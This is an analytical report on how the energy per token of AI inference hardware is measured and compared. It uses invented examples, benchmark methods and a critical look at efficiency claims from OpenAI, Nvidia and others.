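Most of the joule figures so far add up estimates for arithmetic and memory traffic. With a working machine there is a more direct method, which is to divide the power it draws by the rate at which it processes tokens:

energy per token (joules) = power (watts) ÷ throughput (tokens per second)

Dividing a chip's power in watts by its output in tokens per second gives joules per token, because one watt is one joule per second. Chip makers usually advertise the inverse, tokens per second per watt, which is the same as tokens per joule. A chip that uses 0.1 joules per token produces 10 tokens per second for each watt, or 10,000 for each kilowatt.

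Tokens per watt, the inverse of energy per token, makes large gains sound larger. A tenfold gain cuts the energy per token by 90 per cent, but going from tenfold to twentyfold saves only another 5 per cent of the original energy.

Higher throughput per watt lets an operator produce more tokens to sell only while power is the limit. NVIDIA's *Maximize AI Factory Energy Efficiency Through Full-Stack Inference and Training Optimizations* points out that local power suppliers cap most AI data centres at a fixed level. If a site has spare power but too few chips, higher throughput per watt lowers the electricity bill but produces no extra tokens.

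### One chip, eight answers

A hypothetical chip is rated at 1,000 watts but draws 800 watts in use while processing 10,000 tokens per second, input and output combined. The other equipment in its server draws 400 watts, and the building's cooling and power conversion add a quarter to the combined power draw. Each request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, so one token in nine is output.

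| What the power figure includes | Watts | Joules per token, input and output | Joules per output token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip, rated power | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Chip, measured power | 800 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| Measured chip plus other equipment | 1,200 | 0.12 | 1.08 |
| Whole facility | 1,500 | 0.15 | 1.35 |

The highest figure, 1.35 joules, is about 17 times the lowest, 0.08 joules, for the same chip doing the same work. A vendor could therefore advertise a seventeenfold advantage over a rival's identical machine by comparing the lowest figure for its own product with the highest for the rival's.

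### What the power figure includes

Rated power is easy to find on a chip's datasheet, and operators have to reserve roughly that much supply, but chips often draw much less. In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an Nvidia H200 GPU rated at 600 watts. The GPU drew about 559 watts while reading four 2,048-token inputs and writing one token for each. When it wrote 128 tokens for each, the average fell to 273 watts. Adiletta and colleagues found an even steeper drop on H100s between prefill (reading the input) and decode (writing the output).

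Rated power overstates a GPU's energy use in decode by a factor of two or three, but hardly at all in prefill. If a rival chip keeps most of its circuits busy in decode, its rated power will be closer to its real draw, so comparing the two on rated power will make the rival look more efficient relative to the GPU than it is.

Running time is no better as a stand-in for energy. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared training and inference runs on Nvidia's older A100 GPU. Energy per GPU differed by a factor of up to 6.6 between runs whose durations matched within 10 per cent. A GPU can use energy moving data or doing useless multiplications on padding in the background without taking longer to finish.

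Researchers mostly read the power from a sensor inside the GPU. Nvidia's software interface gives a running total of energy and a power reading averaged over one second. Vellaisamy and colleagues used the running total because a one-second average blurs events that last a few milliseconds. Both measurements cover the GPU and its own circuitry but omit the CPUs that manage the work, the network cards, the fans and the losses in power supplies.

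This omission matters more for machines that spread a model over hundreds of small chips, because they may use little energy in each chip and a good deal in the links between them. A chip-level figure may leave out the energy used by the links, which a rack-level figure includes.

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) accounts for the energy used by the whole building. It is the facility's total power divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment. In the invented example, 1,500 watts enter the building for every 1,200 that reach the server, for a PUE of 1.25. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for evaluating inference as the production of tokens from energy, puts the industry average at about 1.56 and the leading sites at 1.08 to 1.09. The invented chip would use 0.19 joules per token at an average site and 0.13 at a leading one.

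PUE mostly describes the building, so a comparison of two chips should use the same PUE for both. However, Nvidia designs some racks to run on coolant at 45°C, which can lower a site's PUE because warm water needs less chilling. PUE can also rise when a facility uses less power, because server fans count as computing equipment. If removing fans cut the invented server's power by 100 watts and nothing else changed, the facility's total would fall to 1,400 watts while its PUE rose to 1.27.

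*Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found accelerators take 50 to 70 per cent of a data centre's power. As a rough conversion, a GPU-only figure would be multiplied by 1.4 to 2 to cover the whole data centre. The invented chip takes 53 per cent, near the bottom of the 50 to 70 per cent range.

All of these figures are for a busy machine. If requests arrive only half the time and the chip draws 300 watts while idle, its average power is 550 watts and its average throughput is 5,000 tokens per second, so it uses 0.11 joules per token instead of 0.08. *Position* gives an observed range of 0.3 to 0.7 for the share of capacity that operators turn into output. Chung and colleagues note that Google's published energy figure for its own AI service includes idle machines. Most benchmark figures don't, which is one reason they are hard to compare with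 Google's.

### Which tokens count

Energy per token can be calculated by dividing the total energy by all tokens or by output tokens only. Input tokens use much less energy than output tokens, so longer inputs lower the first figure. They raise the second, because the energy used to process the input is divided among the output tokens alone. Both methods are legitimate, but neither figure means much unless the source also gives the input and output lengths.

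AI agents make energy per token harder to measure. An agent resends its growing history at every step, and operators can reuse the key-value cache from the previous step instead of computing it again. A test that counts the reused tokens as processed input will show very low energy per token, although the chip did almost no computation for those tokens.

Tokens also differ between models. A small model uses little energy per token, but its output may be wrong, and different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens. *Position* proposes counting an energy saving only if accuracy and response time stay within stated tolerances. Even with one model, an operator can improve accuracy by letting it generate more tokens. Vellaisamy and colleagues limited three reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, to 64, 256 or 1,024 tokens. The limit that produced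 the most correct answers did not always produce the most correct answers per joule.

### Guessing several tokens ahead

Speculative decoding, in which a draft model guesses tokens ahead, changes how many tokens each pass of the large model yields. If the draft model proposes four tokens, the large model processes them together with the last confirmed token and makes its own prediction at each position. The software keeps the proposals that come before the first one to fail the check, then adds one token from the large model, so a pass yields between one and five tokens. Developers normally design the check so that the text follows the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone.

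If each proposal has an 80 per cent chance of being accepted, the average yield is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + 0.41, or about 3.4 tokens per pass. At 50 per cent it is 1.9. The large model does the arithmetic for five tokens on every pass, including those that the software discards.

The effect on energy follows from the previous section's figures for a 70-billion-parameter model in HBM. Reading the parameters once takes 3.2 joules, shared across the batch, and the arithmetic takes 0.07 joules for each token processed. The table leaves out the draft model and the cache.

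| Users sharing each pass | No guessing, joules per token | Guessing, 80% pass | Guessing, 50% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| 64 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| 512 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

With one user, good guesses cut the energy per token by two thirds. With 64 users they save nothing, and with 512 they add about 40 per cent. In practice the break-even point may be somewhat above 64 users, because a GPU draws some power even when idle, and guessing can reduce that part of the energy by finishing the work sooner.

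The pass rate depends on the text. Draft models predict routine computer code well and surprising prose badly, and they cannot predict random tokens. A benchmark that uses random tokens will understate the gains from speculative decoding, while one made of repetitive code may overstate them. If only one vendor in a comparison uses the technique, the result reflects differences in software as well as in chips.

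### Why a curve says more than one number

Larger batches use less energy per token but deliver tokens to each user more slowly, so a chip's energy per token depends on how fast it serves each user. The table compares two more invented chips. Each draws 1,000 watts at every speed, which real chips would not do.

| Speed each user receives, tokens per second | Chip A, tokens per second | Chip A, joules per token | Chip B, tokens per second | Chip B, joules per token |
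|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10,000 | 0.10 | 5,000 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 4,000 | 0.25 | 4,500 | 0.22 |
| 400 | 400 | 2.5 | 3,500 | 0.29 |

Chip B is almost nine times as efficient as chip A at 400 tokens per second, but chip A is twice as efficient as chip B at 25, so both makers can truthfully advertise an advantage. A buyer running a chatbot that people read at their own pace should probably choose A, while one running coding agents, where a program waits for each answer, might well prefer B. A plot of throughput against interactivity shows both claims, with the chips' lines crossing near 100 tokens per second.

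Karfakis and colleagues found a crossover of this kind when they simulated one processor serving a 235-billion-parameter model with three kinds of memory of equal bandwidth. Above 20 tokens per second per user, the processor produced 12 to 15 per cent more tokens per joule with HBM than with GDDR7, a graphics memory that holds more but uses more energy per bit. At lower speeds batches can grow, and the larger memories can make up for their higher energy use per bit.

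A useful curve shows each chip at its best settings. Engineers try many batch sizes and numbers of chips, then keep the points where nothing else gives more throughput at the same speed, which form the Pareto frontier. Holding the settings fixed can hide most of a chip's advantage. In the *TokenJoule* simulations, doubling a GPU's memory capacity, memory bandwidth or arithmetic speed saved at most 6 per cent of the energy per token when the settings stayed the same, but up to 31 per cent with new settings for the improved hardware.

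Interactivity on this curve usually means how fast the system writes once the answer has begun, so a system can score well and still keep people waiting several seconds for the first word. A good test also limits that delay.

### The main public tests

MLPerf Inference is the oldest of the three tests that buyers and journalists cite most. MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes results about twice a year. Each benchmark in the test specifies a model, a dataset and an accuracy target. Companies tune their own software, run the benchmarks on their own hardware and submit the results. In the closed division everyone must use the reference model, and the open division allows changes to it. Some scenarios measure maximum throughput with no deadline, and others send requests at irregular intervals and limit the response time.

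The latest round, v6.1, came out on 16 September 2026 with a record 30 entrants, according to Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). The April round had 24. It allowed speculative decoding in a new interactive test of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model (MLCommons, 2026), and v6.1 allows it in two interactive tests.

Measuring power is optional in MLPerf Inference, and few entrants now do it. Those who do put a meter on the electricity supply of the whole system, so the result covers more than the accelerators. *MLPerf Results Show Advances in Machine Learning Inference* (MLCommons, 2022) reports nearly 5,300 performance results and 2,400 power measurements for the September 2022 round. *MLPerf Inference Delivers Power Efficiency and Performance Gains* (MLCommons, 2023) records that nearly half of the 25 entrants measured power the following spring. By September 2025 only two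 of 27 did, Lenovo with a data-centre system and GATEOverflow with a small local device. MLCommons (2025) invited more companies to take part. Digital Matters notes that MLCommons' announcement of v6.1 gives no energy figures.

The size of the machines may explain some of this decline. The largest system in the April 2026 round had 288 accelerators in 72 linked servers, which are much harder to meter than a single server. Commercial motives probably matter too, since a company can publish its speed and leave readers to make assumptions about its energy use.

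Readers who want an energy figure from MLPerf then have to divide performance by rated power, an imperfect substitute for measured power. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* reports Nvidia's claim that its new Vera Rubin hardware delivered 2.5 to 3.7 times the performance of the previous GB300 generation. It also lists 2,300 watts for Vera Rubin against 1,400 for GB300, so throughput per watt rose by a factor of only 1.5 to 2.3.

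Software updates can also reduce a chip's energy per token. NVIDIA (2026) reported that a GB300 rack processed up to 2.7 times as many tokens in April 2026 as in its first entry six months earlier, with the same "power footprint". Calculated from rated power, energy per token fell by up to 63 per cent. But a busier GPU usually draws more power, so the actual saving was probably smaller. Any comparison between a new chip and a GPU needs a date, because a GPU result from six months earlier may be badly out of date.

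MLPerf entrants also choose which tests to run. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) found that the April results from Nvidia, AMD and Intel were only partly comparable because the companies used different models, scenarios and system sizes.

InferenceX is an open-source benchmark that SemiAnalysis, a research firm covering the chip industry, released in October 2025 as InferenceMAX. SemiAnalysis runs the tests itself every night so that the results reflect software updates. For each chip and model, it varies the number of simultaneous users and plots throughput per chip against interactivity. Requests have fixed lengths, such as 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, or the reverse.

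At launch, InferenceMAX covered only Nvidia and AMD GPUs, so it could not be used to check the start-ups' claims. To get throughput per megawatt, it divided throughput by a fixed power allowance for each type of chip, including a share of the power for the server, network and cooling. That suits an operator who has to reserve the power anyway. But because the allowance is the same at every point on a chip's curve, the energy curve is the throughput curve on a different scale, and it does not reflect that GPUs draw less power in decode.

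ML.ENERGY, run by researchers at the University of Michigan, measures the energy that GPUs actually use. Its benchmark runs open models with vLLM, software that many operators use to serve customers, and sends them realistic requests such as science questions and logged chatbot conversations. Once the batch is full, it measures the GPUs' total energy use and divides it by the number of output tokens. The total includes the energy used to process input tokens.

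| Test | Who runs it | How it reports speed | Source of the energy figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLPerf Inference | Entrants, under MLCommons rules | Throughput, often under a response-time limit | Optional meter on the whole system |
| InferenceX | SemiAnalysis | Curve of throughput against interactivity | Fixed allowance per chip, including other equipment (at launch) |
| ML.ENERGY | University of Michigan researchers | Delay between tokens, plotted against energy | Energy counter inside each GPU |

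A fourth test, Hugging Face's AI Energy Score, processes one request at a time. Chung and colleagues object that this leaves the GPU mostly idle and inflates the measured energy use. MLCommons has added MLPerf Endpoints, whose first full results appeared in November 2026. NVIDIA (2026) submitted results for agent workloads, in which the conversation history grows with each turn.

### What drives energy use on H100 and B200 GPUs

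Chung and colleagues, the team behind ML.ENERGY, published the broadest set of measurements in January 2026. They ran 46 models on seven kinds of task in 1,858 configurations, using H100s and the newer B200s, and varied the batch size and the number of GPUs. Their figures cover only GPU energy.

Batch size had the clearest effect on energy per token. Filling the GPU with larger batches cut it by a factor of three to five, while power, throughput and delay all rose. Some large models never reached the batch size where efficiency stops improving. DeepSeek-R1 on eight B200s, for example, was still becoming more efficient when it ran out of memory.

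The task mattered even more, because it determines both the number of tokens and the batch size. Answering science questions with step-by-step reasoning took 4,625 joules per answer, 25 times the 184 joules for ordinary conversation. The reasoning answers were about ten times as long, and their cached keys and values filled the memory, so fewer users fit in each batch. The table shows both effects in one model, Qwen 3 32B, on one B200.

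| | Conversation | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Average output tokens | 627 | 7,035 |
| Largest batch | 512 | 128 |
| Joules per token at batch 128 | 0.209 | 0.312 |
| Joules per token at largest batch | 0.151 | 0.312 |
| Joules per answer | 95 | 2,192 |

The energy per token differs twofold even though the chip, model and number format are the same. A vendor can change its own figure substantially by choosing short answers.

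Storing numbers in fewer bits should save energy, and the previous section's estimates treat it as a simple halving of memory traffic. The measurements are less tidy. Chung and colleagues compared 16-bit and 8-bit versions of the same models:

| Batch size | Comparisons where 8-bit used less energy | Median change in energy from using 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 8–16 | 0 of 7 | +30% |
| 17–64 | 6 of 13 | +1% |
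| 65–256 | 11 of 12 | −11% |

An 8-bit model needs extra steps to convert and rescale numbers. In a small batch, those steps use more energy than the smaller format saves, partly because the GPU's fast 8-bit circuits are idle. A saving that was calculated, or found at another batch size, may therefore not hold on a working server.

Adding GPUs at a fixed batch size nearly always raised the energy per token, because the chips spend time passing data to each other. But an extra GPU can lower the minimum energy per token if its memory allows a larger batch. One H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and GPT-oss 120B left room for a batch of only 64 requests. Two H100s could serve a batch of 2,048, which lowered the minimum energy per token by 68 per cent. One B200 has 180 gigabytes and handled a batch of 3,072, so a second one only added overhead.

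Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, were also energy-efficient. One with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, used 3.6 times less energy per token than a 32-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters.

At equal delay, the newer B200 used less energy than the H100 in 63 of 72 comparisons on language models. The median saving was 35 per cent, and the results ranged from 82 per cent less energy to 53 per cent more. The exceptions included tests that allowed at most 50 milliseconds between tokens, in which two H100s with a batch of 128 could use less energy than one B200 with a batch of 64. Since the limit on delay can change which of two GPUs from the same maker uses less energy, a single ratio between a GPU and a quite different chip deserves some suspicion.

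### When a lower figure only spreads a fixed cost

Some falls in energy per token involve no saving whatever. Vellaisamy and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, split the energy of a batch into a fixed part and a part that grows with the answer:

E(N) = E_fixed + N × E_step

Here N is the number of output tokens per request, E_fixed is the energy used for startup and reading the input, and E_step is the energy of one decode step for the whole batch. If a batch of B requests uses E(N) in total, the energy per output token is E(N) ÷ (B × N). As N grows, total energy rises but energy per token falls, because the fixed part is spread over more tokens.

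Researchers ran five small open models on single H100 and H200 GPUs, using random tokens as input and setting an exact length for each output. In one test, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on an H200 processed 16 inputs of about 4,000 tokens each.

| Output tokens per request | Total energy of the batch | Joules per output token | Joules per token, input and output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,190 J | 7.46 | 0.018 |
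| 512 | 5,930 J | 0.72 | 0.080 |

Efficiency appears to improve tenfold in the third column and to become more than four times worse in the last, though both columns are calculated from the same totals. The same GPU did more work and used five times the energy, and the two conventions divide that energy among different sets of tokens.

A straight line through the two runs gives a fixed energy use of about 1,100 joules plus 9.4 joules per step, or 0.59 joules for each extra token. The 0.59 figure is the useful one for estimating how much more energy a longer answer uses. The line is only an approximation. The team's own fits differed from the measured energy by up to 39 per cent for the shortest answers, though they were within half a per cent for the longest ones.

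Part of the fixed energy use comes from having the GPU switched on. In a lightly loaded H100 run, the GPU's idle power with a model in memory accounted for 61 per cent of the energy. Batching also spreads this energy across requests, but it saves less per request as inputs grow, because reading a long input already keeps the GPU busy. For ten-token answers from the same Llama model, increasing the batch from one request to 16 cut the energy per token 6.3-fold with 512-token inputs, but only 1.2-fold with inputs of about 4,000 tokens.

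These models are much smaller than those behind commercial chatbots, and the researchers used a research library instead of serving software, so the absolute figures don't apply to commercial services. At its most efficient, the 1-billion-parameter model in that test used 0.72 joules per token on an H200, nearly five times what Chung and colleagues measured for a 32-billion-parameter model on a full B200. The split into fixed and growing energy use should generalize better, since any chip has to process the input before it can generate output.

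The trend reverses for very long answers, and energy per token rises. With 16 requests and 512-token inputs, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model used 0.34 joules per token for answers of 128 tokens and 1.6 joules per token for answers of 8,192. The key-value cache grows with every token, so each new token takes more energy to generate. A test that stops after a few hundred tokens would miss this rise, though reasoning models routinely write thousands.

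## Do the published efficiency claims hold up?

Most of the published efficiency ratios are probably accurate for the conditions the vendor chose, but much of the claimed advantage comes from those conditions. Nvidia's newest data-centre GPU is anywhere from 1.5 to 30 times as efficient as the one it replaces, depending on the test. The ratios for competitors' chips vary about as widely. OpenAI's Jalapeño is the best case to start with because OpenAI published enough detail for outsiders to analyse its figures.

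### OpenAI's results for Jalapeño

The figures come from OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (25 August 2026). OpenAI used the fixed-length test from SemiAnalysis's InferenceX benchmark, with about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per request. It ran three open models: its own GPT-OSS 120B and the Chinese models DeepSeek R1 (670 billion parameters) and Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion). It compared Jalapeño with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks, which use Blackwell GPUs, the generation before Rubin.

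OpenAI divided each chip's throughput by its rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. The table gives the highest throughput each chip reached, counting input and output tokens together.

| Model | Nvidia chip | Jalapeño, tokens per second per kilowatt | Nvidia chip, tokens per second per kilowatt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 | 44,960 | 1.9 |
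| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 19,641 | 11,781 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 18,195 | 11,862 | 1.5 |

On DeepSeek R1 that works out at 0.051 joules per token for Jalapeño and 0.085 for the GB300.

OpenAI also published much larger ratios, for the fastest speed at which the Nvidia system could serve one user in these tests.

| Model | Speed for each user, tokens per second | Jalapeño, tokens per second per kilowatt | Nvidia chip, tokens per second per kilowatt | Ratio |
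|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 535 | 22,935 | 427 | 54 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 169 | 12,258 | 118 | 104 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 182 | 6,744 | 120 | 56 |

On DeepSeek R1, the GB300 keeps 1 per cent of its peak throughput at 169 tokens per second, while Jalapeño keeps 62 per cent. Multiplying Jalapeño's 1.7-fold advantage at peak by this 62-fold difference gives roughly the 104-fold figure. Nearly all of that figure therefore reflects the GPU's loss of throughput at one end of its range.

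Multiplying the results by rated power gives throughput per chip, which is higher for the GB300 than for Jalapeño on DeepSeek R1 (about 16,500 tokens per second against 13,700) and Kimi K2.5 (16,600 against 12,700). Jalapeño beat the GB200 on GPT-OSS, by about 11 per cent. TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* calls the per-kilowatt comparison a degree of cherry-picking. That seems a little harsh for a company whose data centres run short of power before money or floor space, but a buyer who can't get enough chips would care about the per-chip figure.

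### Objections to the Jalapeño figures

OpenAI supplied all the numbers. It invited SemiAnalysis to its laboratory, where the firm's analysts ran InferenceX alongside OpenAI's engineers and saw the results firsthand. SemiAnalysis did not run the full suite, according to its report, *OpenAI Jalapeño: Better Than Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). It did check the models' answers on a set of school mathematics problems, and they were as accurate as on Nvidia's chips, so it is unlikely that OpenAI gained speed by using overly imprecise arithmetic. This is more outside scrutiny than most vendors offer, but nobody has yet reproduced the results without OpenAI present.

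The effect of dividing by rated power is harder to assess. OpenAI says Jalapeño's sustained draw stayed at or below 550 watts, 79 per cent of its rating, but it gives no measured figure for the Nvidia chips. If they also drew 79 per cent of their rating, the ratios are unchanged. If they drew a smaller share, Jalapeño's lead shrinks. On Kimi K2.5, the lead would disappear if the GB300 averaged about 720 watts, half its rating. Adiletta and colleagues found that H100s do fall to about half their rating in decode with modest batches. At peak throughput, though, batches are large and the 8,000-token inputs keep the arithmetic circuits busy, so an average of 720 watts is unlikely.

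The rating also excludes the power used by the rest of the system. SemiAnalysis reports that a Jalapeño system has one rack of 128 chips, which takes 130 kilowatts, and a second rack of ordinary processors, which takes about 31 in production. Together they take roughly 1,260 watts per chip, 1.8 times the rating. SemiAnalysis likens the pair's power draw to that of a double-wide GB300 rack. If that means 72 GB300s also need about 160 kilowatts, each accounts for 1.6 times its rating, and Jalapeño's lead falls from 1.7 to about 1.5 on DeepSeek R1 and from 1.5 to 1.35 on Kimi K2.5. Jalapeño still leads every chip SemiAnalysis has tested in almost all conditions in its chart, which counts all the power a site must provide.

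Jalapeño also has newer memory. It uses HBM4, while both Blackwell chips use the previous generation, and SemiAnalysis itself calls the comparison "somewhat incomplete and unfair" for that reason. But newer memory doesn't explain the whole difference, because OpenAI also gave memory a larger share of the power budget than Nvidia did in Rubin, which also uses HBM4. Jalapeño has about 22 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth for each rated watt, compared with 9.6 for Rubin and about 5.6 for the GB300. Its fourfold advantage over the GB300 in bandwidth per watt becomes a 1.5 to 1.9-fold advantage in tokens because arithmetic speed is the limit when batches are large.

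Jalapeño's natural rival is Vera Rubin, Nvidia's current system. Rubin racks were already reaching customers in August, whereas SemiAnalysis expects Jalapeño's production to ramp up gradually through 2027, with most of the output late in the year. OpenAI has not published a comparison of the two. SemiAnalysis made a rough one using results the cloud company CoreWeave released for Rubin in July. It found that Jalapeño produced more output tokens per megawatt and about as many per dollar, even though only the Rubin runs used the technique of guessing several tokens ahead. But CoreWeave's figures came from a pre-production rack, SemiAnalysis had not verified them, and Nvidia has since reported better ones, so it is too early to rank the two chips.

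The most awkward point for OpenAI is that its published comparison had both systems predict one token at a time, while operators of Nvidia systems commonly have the model predict several at once. TechRadar reports that Jalapeño's peak lead drops to roughly 1.5 times against a GB300 that uses this technique. A small drop is expected, since the technique helps little in large batches. OpenAI would presumably reply that Jalapeño can use it too, and SemiAnalysis expects the chip to gain a good deal from it.

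The larger ratios hold up much less well. In SemiAnalysis's July results, GB300 racks served DeepSeek R1 at up to 300 tokens per second per user, so the 169 in OpenAI's table is far below a GB300's top speed. At 169, a well-tuned rack would still be serving many users at once, and the ratio of 104 would be far smaller.

The test's workload is also easy, because every request has a fixed length and is independent of the others, unlike an agent's requests. SemiAnalysis has a separate test for agent workloads, AgentX, which replays recorded coding sessions. As of August, it had seen no AgentX results for Jalapeño, while Nvidia and AMD had published theirs on larger, newer models. OpenAI says Jalapeño's advantage grew in internal tests on OpenAI's frontier models, but it gave no figures.

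OpenAI tested engineering samples of the first version of Jalapeño, so the results could overstate or understate the efficiency of the chips it eventually deploys. The company still has to manufacture Jalapeño in volume and keep large numbers of the chips running, and new chips often disappoint at that stage. But software changes more than doubled throughput at some speeds in under two weeks, and a revised version already in the factory should do about 25 per cent more work per watt.

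The combined evidence supports an efficiency lead of about 1.3 to 1.9 times over Blackwell when replies can be slower, and a larger lead of uncertain size when users want fast replies.

### Nvidia's comparisons with its own older GPUs

Nvidia's best-known efficiency ratio compares the GB300 with Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and H200. In *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt*, Nvidia cites InferenceX data to claim up to 50 times the throughput per megawatt on DeepSeek-R1. It also claims a millionfold gain over six generations, which would take an average improvement of about sixteenfold from each generation to the next.

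Nvidia gives quite different figures elsewhere for the same two generations. The figures in the table are all best cases, taken from that post, Nvidia's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* and its account of its AgentX results.

| Model | Test | GB300's throughput per megawatt, as a multiple of Hopper's |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | AgentX | about 80 |
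| DeepSeek-R1 | InferenceX | 50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | InferenceX, 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out | 40 |
| GLM5.1 | InferenceX | 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AgentX | 15 |
| Kimi K2.6 | InferenceX | 10 |

The choice of model probably matters so much because some models don't fit on one of the older servers. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up nearly 1,500 gigabytes at about 4 bits each, more than the eight GPUs of an H200 server can hold. The operator has to spread the model over several servers with slow links between them, while a GB300 rack joins 72 GPUs on one fast network. The rack's advantage is real, but it comes from the links and memory as much as from efficient chips, and it shrinks for models that fit comfortably on the older server.

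In tests by Chung and colleagues on up to eight GPUs, the B200, another Blackwell GPU, produced a median of only about 1.5 times as many tokens per joule as the H100. The gain within the Blackwell generation is modest too. Converge Digest, which reported the 50-fold figure, also gave the GB300 at most a 1.5-fold advantage over the GB200 in cost per token on inputs of 128,000 tokens.

Nvidia's claim of a tenfold gain for Vera Rubin over Blackwell has had closer scrutiny. Nvidia first made it for the Kimi K2 model, with 32,000 input tokens and 8,000 output tokens. In July 2026 CoreWeave reported the same ratio from a working rack, after running DeepSeek R1 at matched speeds on Rubin and GB200 systems. The next day, *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) compared CoreWeave's results with SemiAnalysis's own.

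CoreWeave had used 2025 results for the GB200, whose software was still immature. Ibarra and colleagues replaced them with July 2026 results for the GB300 and put all the figures on the same power basis, counting all the GPUs and the site power they need.

| Speed for each user, tokens per second | Rubin's output per megawatt over the GB200 in 2025 | Rubin's output per megawatt over the GB300 in July 2026 |
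|---|---|---|
| Up to about 100 | under 3 at the lowest speeds | about 2 |
| 150 | about 10 | between 2 and 4 |
| 200 | about 6 | about 4 |
| 300 | not possible on the GB200 | 5.4 |

The tenfold figure appears only in the comparison with the older results, at 150 tokens per second, the speed Nvidia highlighted. The 5.4 in the last row also needs careful reading, because 300 tokens per second is the limit of what the GB300 can do.

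Comparing Rubin with year-old results is defensible because Rubin's software was immature too, and Ibarra and colleagues accept that two machines at the same early stage make a reasonable pair. The comparison is useful for judging how far the hardware has advanced, but an operator deciding what to install today needs the figures in the last column. Ibarra and colleagues also held the building's overhead constant across the systems. Nvidia says Blackwell sites run at a power usage effectiveness of 1.25 and Rubin sites at 1.1. That difference would add at most another 14 per cent to Rubin's lead, and only in buildings designed for warm-water cooling.

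### The same two GPUs, from 1.4 to 30

In August, Nvidia claimed a larger gain. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* gives Rubin 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the GB300 on agent workloads. That figure is for DeepSeek V4 Pro at 160 tokens per second per user. Nvidia ran the tests itself, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed them.

SemiAnalysis later published its own AgentX results, which Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Rises Premarket* summarises. At 170 tokens per second, Rubin delivered up to 67 times as many tokens per dollar as the GB300. But in SemiAnalysis's model of data-centre finances, Rubin earned only 39 per cent more revenue per gigawatt than the GB300's strongest configuration. That ratio of 1.39 does not measure energy efficiency, because revenue depends on token prices as well as output. The gap between 67 and 1.39 gives some idea of how much the comparison depends on whether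 the older machine runs at a speed that suits it.

In November NVIDIA reported that its Rubin GPUs had more than ten times the throughput per kilowatt of its GB300s on MLPerf Endpoints, the agent benchmark from MLCommons, this time at 50 tokens per second for each user. According to the footnote, 32 Rubin GPUs running Kimi K3 served 1,024 requests at once and produced 41,414 tokens per second on 101 kilowatts. The 48 GB300s served only 48 requests at once, one for each GPU, and produced 2,210 tokens per second on 60 kilowatts. The Rubin GPUs therefore produced 410 tokens per second per kilowatt and the GB300s produced 37, a ratio of 11.

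Both systems had to deliver at least 50 tokens per second to each user. Rubin barely met this requirement at 50.4, while the GB300 ran at 56.2, presumably because the next larger batch that Nvidia tried fell below 50. A batch slightly larger than 48 might have passed and improved the GB300's result. The power figures are also odd, because the GB300 system's 60 kilowatts is less than the combined rating of its 48 GPUs, while the Rubin system's 101 kilowatts is well above that of its 32. If the two figures cover different equipment, the ratio probably understates Rubin's lead. MLCommons had verified the GB300 result but was still reviewing Rubin's.

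On MLPerf Inference, the older test, Rubin's lead per rated watt was only 1.5 to 2.3 times.

### Claims from Groq, Cerebras, Taalas and Positron

Several of the numbers attached to more specialised chips measure speed, and readers can easily mistake them for energy savings.

Nvidia claims that its Groq 3 LPX, a rack of chips that keep a model's parameters in SRAM, gives up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt when paired with Vera Rubin, apparently relative to Blackwell. The claim is for trillion-parameter models with long inputs. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Nvidia put the gain over Rubin alone at roughly three to five times, on a two-trillion-parameter model with 400,000 tokens already in the cache. If Rubin accounts for the factor of ten that Nvidia usually claims over Blackwell, the LPX adds a factor of about 3.5, which is within that range. This is only a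 rough check because the workloads differ, but it suggests that most of the 35-fold gain comes from the Rubin GPUs and from comparing them with the older Blackwell.

The first outside test of the LPX measured only speed, so it can't be used to work out how many joules each token took. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI services, recorded 3,431 output tokens per second on Gemma 4 31B, Google's open model, with inputs of 100,000 tokens. The next-fastest public service managed 870. Artificial Analysis sent its requests one at a time to a private, pre-release service, while the other services were handling ordinary customers. Gemma 4 31B also fits inside a single LPX rack, unlike a trillion-parameter model. The test does show that the rack is very fast for one user.

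Cerebras claims that its new CS4 system runs up to 30 times faster than GPUs, again with no energy figure. Its chief system architect, Jean-Philippe Fricker, also told the Hot Chips audience that the CS4 has 2,000 times the memory bandwidth of a Rubin chip, which is about right (43 petabytes per second against 22 terabytes per second). But a Rubin rack contains 72 of those GPUs, and the CS4 has about 27 times the bandwidth of the whole rack. Neither ratio can be converted into joules without the system's power draw.

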